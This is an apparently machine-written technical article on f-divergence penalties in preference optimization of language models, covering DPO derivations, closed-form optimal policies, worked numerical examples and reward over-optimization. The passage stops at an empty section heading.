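# f-Divergence Penalties in Preference Optimization of Language Models

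## The reference-policy penalty and the f-divergence family

Preference optimization trains a language model that can already write fluent text and, in most cases, follow instructions. It uses comparisons in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely, while a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The standard penalty is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, one of a large family of measures called f-divergences. In 2023 researchers began replacing it with other f-divergences, largely because models trained the standard way tend to produce less varied text.

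A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. The literature calls this distribution the policy (π) for the model being trained and the reference policy (π_ref) for the fixed starting model. The formulas below omit x because it stays the same within each formula.

### Comparisons, rewards and over-optimization

A comparison shows which of two answers is better but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952, fills the gap by giving each answer a hidden score r(y) and setting

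P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Several later derivations use this fact.

In the classical pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second neural network called the reward model learns to estimate the scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. It is trained to minimize −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the collected pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its answers score highly.

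The learned reward only approximates what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the resulting damage in a synthetic setting where a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced the human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on the labels, then optimized a policy against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. More comparisons and larger proxies reduced the effect.

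How far a policy can safely move therefore depends on the data behind the reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe a fixed divergence budget around the reference policy as the consensus remedy and ask how large it should be. In their theoretical model, which treats the true rewards as independent Gaussian draws, the achievable gain grows like √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The useful budget thus grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 nats. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model agree with the predicted dependence on M, but they only weakly distinguish √log M from log M, since the two curves fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiments also select or reweight samples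 from a fixed model without training a policy.

### The penalized objective and the DPO loss

Most methods impose the limit softly, by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

maximize over π: E_(y∼π)[r(y)] − β · D(π, π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. D measures the policy's drift from the reference policy, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers.

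There is little evidence that the penalty does more than limit distance. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A large KL can come from changes unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little KL. This is a fair criticism of KL as a measure of distance, but it would apply to any measure based only on probabilities, including the other f-divergences.

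Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. With reverse KL as the penalty, the best policy has the form π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the unknown Z cancels. Replacing π* by the policy under training then yields the DPO loss:

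L_DPO = −E log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

with the average running over the preference pairs.

The penalty no longer appears explicitly, but β still sets its strength. If β = 0.1 and the preferred answer should win 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, the log ratios of the two answers must differ by 10. The policy therefore has to raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. Over a response of 200 tokens (the word pieces a model writes one at a time), this averages 0.05 nats per token. With β = 1, a factor of 2.7 would be enough.

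Dropping the reward model does not remove over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes DPO-type methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

### f-divergences

Write u = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the density ratio of a response: u = 2 means that training has doubled its probability. An f-divergence passes every ratio through a convex function f, the generator, and averages the results under the reference policy:

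D_f(π, π_ref) = E_(y∼π_ref)[ f(u) ], with f(1) = 0.

The average of u under the reference policy is 1, because the probabilities in π sum to one. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(u) is then at least f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The formula assumes that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, as a language model with a softmax output does.

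The table lists the generators that *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) collects for preference training. The last column works out an example, using natural logarithms, in which the reference policy splits its probability 50/50 between two responses and the trained policy splits it 90/10, so the trained-to-reference ratios are 1.8 and 0.2.

| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Derivative f′(u) | Value for 90/10 against 50/50 |
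|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | 0.368 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | 0.511 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.203 |
| Total variation | ½∣u − 1∣ | ½ for u > 1, −½ for u < 1 | 0.400 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | 0.640 |

The derivative f′ of the generator gives the rate at which the penalty changes as a response's probability increases, and it appears in the training losses. Adding a multiple of (u − 1) to the generator shifts f′ by a constant but leaves the divergence unchanged, so papers can give different generators for the same divergence. The α-divergences are a one-parameter family that interpolates between the forward and reverse KL divergences.

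The values in the last column are on different scales, so a given β does not restrain the policy equally under each divergence. For Jensen-Shannon, the scale also depends on the definition. The usual definition averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, whereas the generator in the table adds them, which makes the result twice as large. A penalty strength of 0.1 with this generator equals 0.2 with the usual definition.

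### Fitting one peak to a two-peaked target

Researchers comparing divergences often call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. Both labels come from a standard exercise in which a distribution with one peak is fitted to a target with two.

Suppose a single bell curve is used to approximate a target that is an equal mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and +3. Minimizing forward KL, here KL(target‖approximation), makes the approximation match the target's mean and variance, as *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019) shows. The result is a curve centred at 0 with standard deviation 3.2. It covers both peaks, but it is highest at 0, where the target has very little density and the approximation's density is about 28 times the target's. Reverse KL, KL(approximation‖target), instead has two local minima, one near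 each peak, as *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates with the same kind of mixture.

Forward and reverse KL behave differently because they average over different distributions. Forward KL averages log(target/approximation) over samples from the target, so it penalizes the approximation heavily for giving too little probability to a region where the target has substantial probability. Reverse KL averages log(approximation/target) over samples from the approximation. A peak that the approximation misses adds no term to this average, but placing probability where the target has almost none increases it greatly.

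*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, shows that if the peaks do not overlap and the approximation must equal one of them, its reverse KL is −log of that peak's weight. With weights of 70% and 30%, the reverse KL is 0.36 for the heavier peak and 1.20 for the lighter one, so minimizing it selects the heavier peak. In the equal mixture above, the reverse KL is about log 2, or 0.69, for either peak.

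Other divergences fall between forward and reverse KL or outside that range. In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) computed the single Gaussian that best fits a mixture of Gaussians under each divergence. Its standard deviation was 1.63 for reverse KL, 1.75 for Jensen-Shannon and 1.83 for forward KL. Chi-squared gave the widest fit, 1.93, but they define it with the target in the numerator of the ratio. The table above defines chi-squared with the policy in the numerator, so this result does not carry over to it.

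Reverse KL tends to be mode-seeking when the approximation is too simple for its target or the optimization is imperfect. When Zhang and colleagues used reverse KL to train a flexible neural network on seven Gaussians arranged in a circle, the network covered all seven. The training schedule helped by blurring the target heavily at first, so that distant peaks could influence the network's training.

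### Penalty and fitting measure

Preference training can use a divergence in two ways. As a penalty, it measures distance from the reference policy and, together with the reward and β, determines which policy is best. As a fitting measure, it compares the trained policy with a target specified in advance and governs how training approaches that target.

Changing the penalty changes the optimal policy even for a model of unlimited capacity. Suppose there are two responses with rewards 5 and 0, a 50/50 reference policy and β = 1. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.993 with a reverse KL penalty and 0.910 with a forward KL penalty. By contrast, changing the divergence used to fit a fixed target policy leaves the target the same. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that every divergence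 has its minimum at the target if the model family contains it. If the family does not contain it, the best reachable policy can depend heavily on the divergence. Even if it does, some divergences may make the target easier to find by gradient descent.

The two roles are easy to confuse because standard RLHF has reverse KL in both. Inserting the optimal policy π* from the DPO derivation into the objective gives

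E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Since log Z does not depend on π, maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from π to π*.

Wang and colleagues use the two-peaked picture to motivate new penalties, arguing that reverse KL's mode-seeking reduces diversity. But the picture shows a restricted model being fitted to a fixed target. Changing f in the penalty moves the target, so the effect on diversity needs its own analysis.

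### Three meanings of f, and two names that swap

The f in the names of these methods does not always refer to the same part of the objective. In Wang and colleagues' f-DPO, f generates the penalty, while in f-DPG, the policy-gradient method of Go and colleagues, it generates the fitting measure. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also use f for the fitting measure in *f-PO*, and they mention that f-DPO changed only the regularization term.

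In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use f for a convex classification loss, not an f-divergence generator. This f takes as input the quantity inside the DPO loss, β times the difference between the two log ratios. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives SLiC. Tang and colleagues require f to slope downwards at zero, so that training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

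The KL names cause more trouble, because papers disagree on which divergence is "reverse KL" and which is "forward KL". The confusion comes from the order of the ratio. f-GAN puts the target on top, so −log u gives KL(model‖target), which is correctly named "reverse KL". f-PO takes some of its generators and their names from f-GAN but puts the policy on top, so its "reverse KL" generator, −log u, gives KL(target‖policy), which f-DPO and f-DPG call forward KL. f-PO notes in a footnote that its argument order differs from the conventional one.

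| Method | Role of f | Ratio u | Name for u log u | Name for −log u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | penalty | policy / reference | reverse KL | forward KL |
| f-DPG | fitting measure | policy / target | reverse KL | forward KL |
| f-PO | fitting measure | policy / target | forward KL | reverse KL |
| f-GAN | fitting measure | target / model | KL | reverse KL |
| GPO | classification loss | none | – | – |

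Han and colleagues recover DPO from their framework as the −log u case and call it an instance of reverse KL. However, their calculation treats the recorded preference label as the target and compares it with the policy's predicted probability of that label. DPO is maximum likelihood on those labels, which minimizes a forward KL. DPO thus combines a reverse KL penalty with a forward KL fit over the outcomes of comparisons rather than over whole responses.

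From here on, the trained policy π is always the numerator of the ratio u. Reverse KL means KL(π‖π_ref), with generator u log u, and forward KL means KL(π_ref‖π), with generator −log u. When a divergence measures how well the policy fits a target distribution, the target replaces π_ref and the terms "reverse" and "forward" keep these meanings, even if the original paper labels them differently.

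## Which divergences give a closed-form optimal policy

DPO requires the optimal policy to determine the reward up to a constant, which it does under the reverse KL penalty. Another f-divergence can replace reverse KL in a DPO-style method only if it has the same property. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon have it. Chi-squared has it only for responses that the optimal policy gives nonzero probability, and total variation lacks it almost entirely.

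### The optimality conditions

Written as a sum over responses, the problem is to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

subject to Σ π(y) = 1 and π(y) ≥ 0. The reward term is linear in π and the penalty is convex. Any policy that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems, is therefore a global maximum, and a strictly convex f allows only one.

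Each constraint has a multiplier, which works like a price on that constraint. Let λ be the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and μ(y) the multiplier for the requirement that π(y) is not negative. Wang and colleagues derive these conditions for f-DPO, with α(y) where μ(y) stands here:

- Stationarity: r(y) − β f′(u(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0 for every response.
- Feasibility: the probabilities sum to one and none is negative.
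- Sign of the multiplier: μ(y) ≥ 0 for every response.
- Complementary slackness: μ(y) π(y) = 0 for every response, so a response with positive probability has μ(y) = 0.

Differentiating π_ref · f(π/π_ref) with respect to π cancels the factor π_ref, so the stationarity condition contains f′(u). For a response with positive probability, the condition reduces to r(y) − β f′(u(y)) = λ. The left side is the marginal gain from giving the response slightly more probability, which is its reward minus the extra penalty. At the optimum, this gain is the same for every response with positive probability, because otherwise shifting some probability from a response with a lower gain to one with a higher gain would improve the objective. For a response with zero probability, the marginal gain is at most λ, so shifting even a small amount of probability to it would not improve the objective.

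### Theorem 1 of f-DPO

If every response keeps some probability, all the μ(y) are zero and the reward is

r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ.

The multiplier λ depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β f′(u(y₁)) − β f′(u(y₂))).

Replacing the optimal policy with the trained one in this probability gives the f-DPO loss. Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues requires that the reference policy assign every response positive probability, that f′ be invertible, and that f′ be undefined at zero.

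The condition at zero prevents the optimal policy from giving any response zero probability. For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1 falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the marginal gain from making a response more likely, r − β f′(u), grows without limit, however low its reward r. Invertibility ensures that different ratios correspond to different rewards.

Strictly, f′(u) must fall to minus infinity as u approaches zero, and checking whether f′ is undefined at zero is only a convenient test for this. The formula f′(u) = e^(−1/u), for example, is undefined at zero, but its limit there is 0, so the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses the limits of f′ directly. For any strictly convex, differentiable generator, its Proposition 2 gives the optimal ratio as the inverse of f′ at (r − λ)/β when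 (r − λ)/β is above the limit of f′ at zero, and as zero otherwise.

Any policy that gives every response positive probability is also optimal for the reward r(y) = β f′(u(y)) plus any constant, because all the KKT conditions then hold. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that two rewards differing only by a constant lead to the same optimal policy.

| Divergence | f′ as u → 0 | f′ as u → ∞ | Optimal ratio u |
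|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −∞ | ∞ | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) |
| Forward KL | −∞ | 0 | β/(λ − r) |
| Jensen-Shannon | −∞ | log 2 | s/(2 − s), with s = exp((r − λ)/β) |
| Chi-squared | −2 | ∞ | 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), or 0 if this is negative |
| Total variation | −½ | ½ | 0, 1, or whatever probability remains |

Jensen-Shannon, forward KL, reverse KL and the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1 all have generators whose slope is invertible and falls to minus infinity at zero. Chi-squared also has an invertible slope, but it is finite at zero, so a response with a low enough reward gets no probability. The policy can then be used to infer only that this reward is below a cutoff. Adding reverse KL to chi-squared fixes this, because the mixed generator u log u + (u − 1)² has slope log u + 2u − 1, which falls to minus infinity at zero. Wu and colleagues include this generator among the admissible ones.

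For the mixed generator, finding the optimal policy from the reward means solving log u + 2u − 1 = (r − λ)/β for u, which requires the Lambert W function. A preference loss doesn't need this step because it expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so it needs only f′ in closed form.

### Where the normalizing constant belongs

Inverting the stationarity condition gives the general optimum under the conditions of Theorem 1:

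π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β).

The constant λ is inside the inverse of f′, but Wang and colleagues first write the solution with a factor Z outside it, as π*(y) = (1/Z) · π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹(r(y)/β). Wang's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences*, repeats this formula unchanged. The formula is correct for reverse KL, where the inverse is an exponential and subtracting a constant in the exponent is the same as dividing the result by a factor. Only exponentials turn every shift of their argument into a factor, so the formula holds only for reverse KL, up to rescaling the generator or adding a multiple of u − 1 to it.

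The formula can fail badly with forward KL. With a 50/50 reference policy, β = 1 and rewards of 1 and 2, the inverse of f′(u) = −1/u is −1/v, so the formula gives −1 and −0.5. These normalize to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the response with the lower reward gets the higher probability. Subtracting 3 from both rewards leaves their difference unchanged but changes the probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3. The true optimum is 0.293 and 0.707 in both cases.

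The error doesn't affect f-DPO, because Wang and colleagues switch to the form with λ inside the inverse before proving Theorem 1. It would affect anyone who used the first formula to compute or sample from a target policy. The correct placement appeared before f-DPO in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), whose conditions for reinforcement learning with α-divergence penalties include an additive normalizing term and a separate non-negativity multiplier.

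Wu and colleagues show that λ is unique. The inverse of f′ is strictly increasing, so raising λ lowers every ratio and therefore the total probability. Only one value of λ makes the total equal to one, and bisection finds it when the list of responses is short. For a language model, the sum runs over every possible text, which makes the search impractical. Methods that learn from pairs of responses avoid this problem because λ cancels.

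### Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon

For reverse KL, setting log u + 1 equal to (r − λ)/β gives u = exp((r − λ)/β − 1). Because the probabilities sum to one, λ = β log Z − β, with Z as in the DPO derivation. The result is DPO's optimal policy, an exponential tilt of the reference policy. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the same form and notes that the optimum is unique. Reverse KL is the only one of the three divergences for which λ has an explicit formula for any number of responses.

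For forward KL, −1/u = (r − λ)/β gives

u = β/(λ − r).

The ratio of a response's optimal probability to its reference probability is β/(λ − r), where r is the response's reward. Ratios must be positive, so λ must exceed the highest reward. When λ equals the highest reward plus β, no ratio exceeds 1, so the solution lies between those two values and the search for λ starts from an interval of width β. A response whose reward is 10β below λ keeps a tenth of its reference probability. Under reverse KL, a drop of 10β in reward divides the ratio by about 22,000.

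For Jensen-Shannon, set s = exp((r − λ)/β). Then log(2u/(1 + u)) = (r − λ)/β means that 2u = s(1 + u), and so

u = s/(2 − s).

Here s must stay below 2, so λ must exceed the highest reward minus β log 2. The convex conjugate of the generator, f*(v) = max_u [uv − f(u)], gives an independent check because its derivative is the inverse of f′. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) lists the Jensen-Shannon conjugate as −log(2 − e^v) for v < log 2. Its derivative is e^v/(2 − e^v), which is the same ratio with v = (r − λ)/β.

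### Total variation

The total variation generator has a kink at u = 1 and a constant slope on either side, so f′ has no inverse, but a direct argument gives the optimum. Moving a small probability ε from response y to the best response lowers y below its reference probability and raises the best response above its own. This increases the reward by ε times the reward gap between the two responses and the penalty by β(½ε + ½ε) = βε, so the move improves the objective exactly when the gap is larger than β.

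The optimal policy therefore takes all the probability from every response whose reward is more than β below the best, and gives it to the best response. All other responses keep their reference probabilities. If no response is more than β below the best, the optimal policy is the reference policy.

The optimal policy under total variation carries very little information about the rewards. Apart from the best response, every response whose reward is within β of the highest has u = 1, and every response further below has u = 0, whatever its exact reward. The ratio for the best response depends on how much probability the others gave up, not on how good it is. A pairwise loss built from f′ would also have zero gradient almost everywhere, because the slope of f is constant on each side of the kink. Wang and colleagues leave total variation to future work.

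### A worked example

In this example, β = 1 and three responses, A, B and C, have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1.2 and 2, so the less likely responses have higher rewards. Scaling each smooth generator so that f″(1) = 1 makes the penalties comparable. This doubles the Jensen-Shannon generator, halves the chi-squared one, and leaves reverse and forward KL unchanged.

| Penalty | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1.2) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | Reward at which u = 1 |
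|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.68 | – |
| Chi-squared | 0.160 | 0.608 | 0.232 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Reverse KL | 0.195 | 0.517 | 0.288 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.202 | 0.440 | 0.358 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Forward KL | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.398 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1.68 | – |

The chi-squared row is the easiest to check by hand. With the halved generator, the ratio is 1 + r − λ, and λ equals the average reward under the reference policy, 0.68. The ratios are 0.32, 1.52 and 2.32, all nonnegative, and multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives the row. For forward KL, λ solves 0.5/λ + 0.4/(λ − 1.2) + 0.1/(λ − 2) = 1, which gives λ ≈ 2.25.

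Among the smooth penalties, moving down the table from chi-squared to forward KL shifts probability from B to both A and C. Forward KL puts the most probability on the rare, good response but also keeps the most on the common, bad one. B loses probability relative to the reference under forward KL, even though its reward is well above the reference average. This happens because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds the level at which u = 1 (last column), and under forward KL that level is 1.25, just above B's reward.

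How much probability an answer gains or loses depends on the rewards of all the answers, including its own. In this example, forward KL also puts more probability on the best response than the other smooth penalties do, so a "mass-covering" penalty does not necessarily give a flatter policy.

Under a total variation penalty, the optimal policy changes in steps as β varies. For any β between 0.8 and 2, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.8 it puts all the probability on C, and above 2 it equals the reference policy. With β = 1, the optimum would also stay the same if B's reward were between 1 and 2 or A's were below 1.

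### Why equal β is not an equal penalty

The scaling by f″(1) comes from what happens near the reference policy. When u is close to 1, f′(u) is approximately f′(1) + f″(1)(u − 1). Putting this into the stationarity condition and requiring the probabilities to sum to one gives

u(y) ≈ 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/(β f″(1)),

where r̄ is the average reward under the reference policy. For small changes, then, every smooth f-divergence leads to the same policy, and the penalty strength that matters is the product β f″(1). If the three rewards in the example shrink to a tenth of their size, the four smooth penalties all give probabilities within 0.002 of 0.466, 0.420 and 0.114. Total variation has no second derivative at 1, so no such scaling exists for it, and it leaves the reference policy unchanged.

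Skipping the scaling can have a large effect. With the Jensen-Shannon generator from the f-DPO paper, for which f″(1) = ½, the same example at β = 1 gives 0.067, 0.257 and 0.676, so the best response receives 0.676 instead of 0.358. Most of the difference between 0.676 and the reverse KL result of 0.288 comes from the penalty being half as strong, so comparing the two directly could greatly exaggerate how strongly Jensen-Shannon favors high-reward responses.

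Wang and colleagues use β = 0.1 for every divergence they test in their f-DPO experiment on film reviews. Their generators for reverse KL, forward KL and the α-divergences all have f″(1) = 1, while the Jensen-Shannon generator has f″(1) = 1/2, so near the reference policy the Jensen-Shannon runs had half the penalty of the others. Matching f″(1) makes the penalties equal only for small changes from the reference. Once rewards differ by more than about β, as in the worked example, the penalties depend on the full shape of f, and no single constant makes two divergences equivalent. A fairer experiment would vary β for each divergence and compare policies that have moved equally far from the reference or reached the same reward.

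### Sensitivity to errors in the reward

The closed form also shows how errors in the reward affect the optimal policy under each penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that the optimal policy under any f-divergence is also optimal under reverse KL for a transformed reward, β log u plus a constant, where u is the optimal ratio under the f-divergence. With λ held fixed, the transformed reward changes by 1/(u f″(u)) per unit change in the original reward. That rate is 1 for reverse KL, u for forward KL and, with the scaling above, (1 + u)/2 for Jensen-Shannon and 1/u for chi-squared.

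In the worked example, C has a ratio of 3.98 under forward KL, so overestimating its reward by 0.1 has roughly the same effect as overestimating it by 0.4 under reverse KL, before λ adjusts. Chi-squared reduces the effect of reward errors on responses that have gained probability and increases it on those that have lost probability. The transformation is not a fixed function of a response's reward, because λ depends on the rewards of all responses to the prompt.

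Wu and colleagues arrive at the same quantity in a different problem, learning from comparisons collected during training. They bound the regret, which is the total shortfall from the optimal penalized objective over the course of learning, and the bound is proportional to the largest value of this rate. That value is 1 for reverse KL, at least 1 for forward KL, and below 1 for two mixed generators, u log u + (u − 1)² and u log u − log u. They conclude that the mixed generators have tighter guarantees than reverse KL.

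That advantage disappears once the generators are scaled to have f″(1) = 1. The mixed generators have f″(1) equal to 3 and 2, so at the same β they penalize small changes three times and twice as strongly as reverse KL. Dividing them by 3 and 2 gives rates of 3/(1 + 2u), which is above 1 for every response that loses probability, and 2u/(1 + u), which is above 1 for every response that gains. Unless all responses have the same reward, some lose probability and others gain it, so both constants exceed reverse KL's value of 1. In simulations with ten possible responses, Wu and colleagues report smaller shortfalls for the two mixed generators, which the stronger penalties might also explain.

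## How strongly each divergence penalizes rare and dropped responses

At the optimum, every response with positive probability satisfies r − βf′(u) = λ, so the larger βf′(u) is at a given ratio u, the more reward a response needs to reach that ratio. The limit of f′ at zero determines whether the optimal policy can drop a response entirely. The limit at infinity determines how much reward it takes to raise the probability of a response that the reference policy almost never gives.

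Each smooth generator in the table is shifted and scaled so that f′(1) = 0 and f″(1) = 1, which makes the penalties comparable. With this normalization, βf′(u) is the reward of a response at ratio u minus the break-even reward, at which a response keeps its reference probability. Total variation has a kink at 1, so it keeps its usual form. The mixed penalty, reverse KL plus ½(u − 1)², comes from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which uses it in a DPO variant called chi-squared preference optimization.

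| Divergence | f′(u) | Limit as u → 0 | Limit as u → ∞ | Upper bound on the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | u − 1 | −1 | ∞, as fast as u | none |
| Mixed | ½(u − 1 + log u) | −∞ | ∞, as fast as u/2 | none |
| Reverse KL | log u | −∞ | ∞, as fast as log u | none |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −∞ | 1/α | 1/(α(1 − α)) |
| Jensen-Shannon | 2 log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | 1.39 | 2.77 |
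| Forward KL | 1 − 1/u | −∞ | 1 | none |
| Total variation | ±½ | −½ | ½ | 1 |

### Dropped responses and bounded penalties

Only total variation and chi-squared let the optimal policy drop responses, and chi-squared does so once a response's reward is β below break-even. The other penalties leave every response some probability. For a response to fall to a thousandth of its reference probability, its reward must be 6.9β below break-even under reverse KL, 12.4β under Jensen-Shannon and 999β under forward KL.

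The total penalty for dropping a response can be small even when the slope at zero is infinite. Under reverse KL, removing a response with reference probability p and rescaling the rest gives a penalty of −log(1 − p), or about 0.01 for a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time. A policy that has not reached the exact optimum can therefore lose responses with little penalty under reverse KL. Forward KL is the only divergence in the table that gives an infinite penalty for removing a response completely.

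An f-divergence is at most f(0) plus the limit of f′ at infinity, a value reached when the two policies have no responses in common. Both terms are finite for Jensen-Shannon, total variation and the α-divergences between forward and reverse KL. Forward KL is unbounded because f(0) is infinite, and reverse KL and chi-squared are unbounded because f′ grows without limit. If the penalty is bounded, a large enough gain in reward outweighs any amount of drift from the reference policy. With Jensen-Shannon, any policy whose average reward is more than 2.77β above the reference policy's scores better than the reference.

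### The reward that gives a rare response half the probability

The following calculation does not come from the literature; it applies the stationarity condition to a simple case. One response has reference probability ε, and all the others share one lower reward. For the favoured response to end up with probability ½, its ratio must be 1/(2ε), and the ratio of the others must be 1/(2(1 − ε)). Subtracting the two stationarity conditions gives the reward advantage it needs:

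Δ = β[ f′(1/(2ε)) − f′(1/(2(1 − ε))) ].

| Divergence | Δ for ε = 0.1 | Δ for ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 4.4β | 500,000β |
| Mixed | 3.3β | 250,000β |
| Reverse KL | 2.2β | 13.8β |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.7β | 2.2β |
| Forward KL | 1.6β | 2.0β |
| Total variation | β | β |

For total variation, β is the threshold at which the optimal policy jumps from the reference policy to the favoured response.

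The penalties differ by a factor of about four for a response with a 10% reference probability, and by a factor of 500,000 for a one-in-a-million response. Under reverse KL, each further tenfold drop in ε adds 2.3β to the required advantage. A 200-token text at one nat per token has a probability of e^(−200), so it would need an advantage of 200β under reverse KL but only 2β under forward KL.

When f′ has a finite limit at infinity, rarity no longer keeps a response's probability near zero once its advantage passes a threshold. Under forward KL, as ε shrinks to zero, the favoured response's probability tends to 0 if Δ is below β and to 1 − β/Δ if Δ is above it. An advantage of 10β thus gives it 90% of the probability, no matter how rare it was. The threshold for Jensen-Shannon is 1.39β. The same calculation applies to a group of responses with equal rewards, such as all answers containing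 a phrase that the reward model overrates, if ε is the group's total probability.

The penalty on rare responses matters because a reward model learns mostly from responses that the reference policy gives fairly often, so it has little evidence about rare ones. Forward KL is the best penalty in the table at preserving low-reward responses, but one of the weakest against a rare response with an inflated reward. A penalty can be strong in both cases. For example, the generator ½(u − 1)² − log u has slope u − 1 − 1/u, which is as steep as forward KL near zero and as steep as chi-squared at large ratios.

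### One misjudged response

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how such an error arises. A common response has reference probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare responses each have reference probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The remaining responses have reward 0. The probability that neither rare response appears in the data does not vanish as n grows, and when neither appears, the fitted reward model may swap their rewards.

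Solving the stationarity conditions for n = 1,000 with the swapped rewards gives the probability that each optimal policy puts on the bad response:

| Penalty, with f″(1) = 1 | β = 0.07 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Reverse KL | 56% | 1.1% |
| Forward KL | 90% | 70% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 98% | 75% |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% |

Reverse KL is safe at the larger β but fails at the smaller one. Huang and colleagues prove that their chi-squared method can come within about 1/√n of the common response's reward, and show that DPO cannot perform comparably at any β. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal ratio is at most of order 1 + R/β under their mixed penalty, compared with e^(R/β) under reverse KL.

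Chi-squared has this role because of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For any quantity e(y), such as the reward model's error,

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ √( χ²(π, π_ref) · Var_ref(e) ),

where χ² is the divergence with generator (u − 1)². A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses is therefore also accurate, on average, for any policy that is close in chi-squared. Reverse KL gives no such bound from the variance alone.

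*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a related guarantee for a learned reward that has correlation ρ with the true reward under the reference policy. The true gain is at least (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ, with both gains measured in standard deviations. At ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the learned reward must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement. If the trained policy gives half its probability to a response that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, χ² is about 250,000 and the required rise is about 300 standard deviations.

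### Heavy-tailed reward errors

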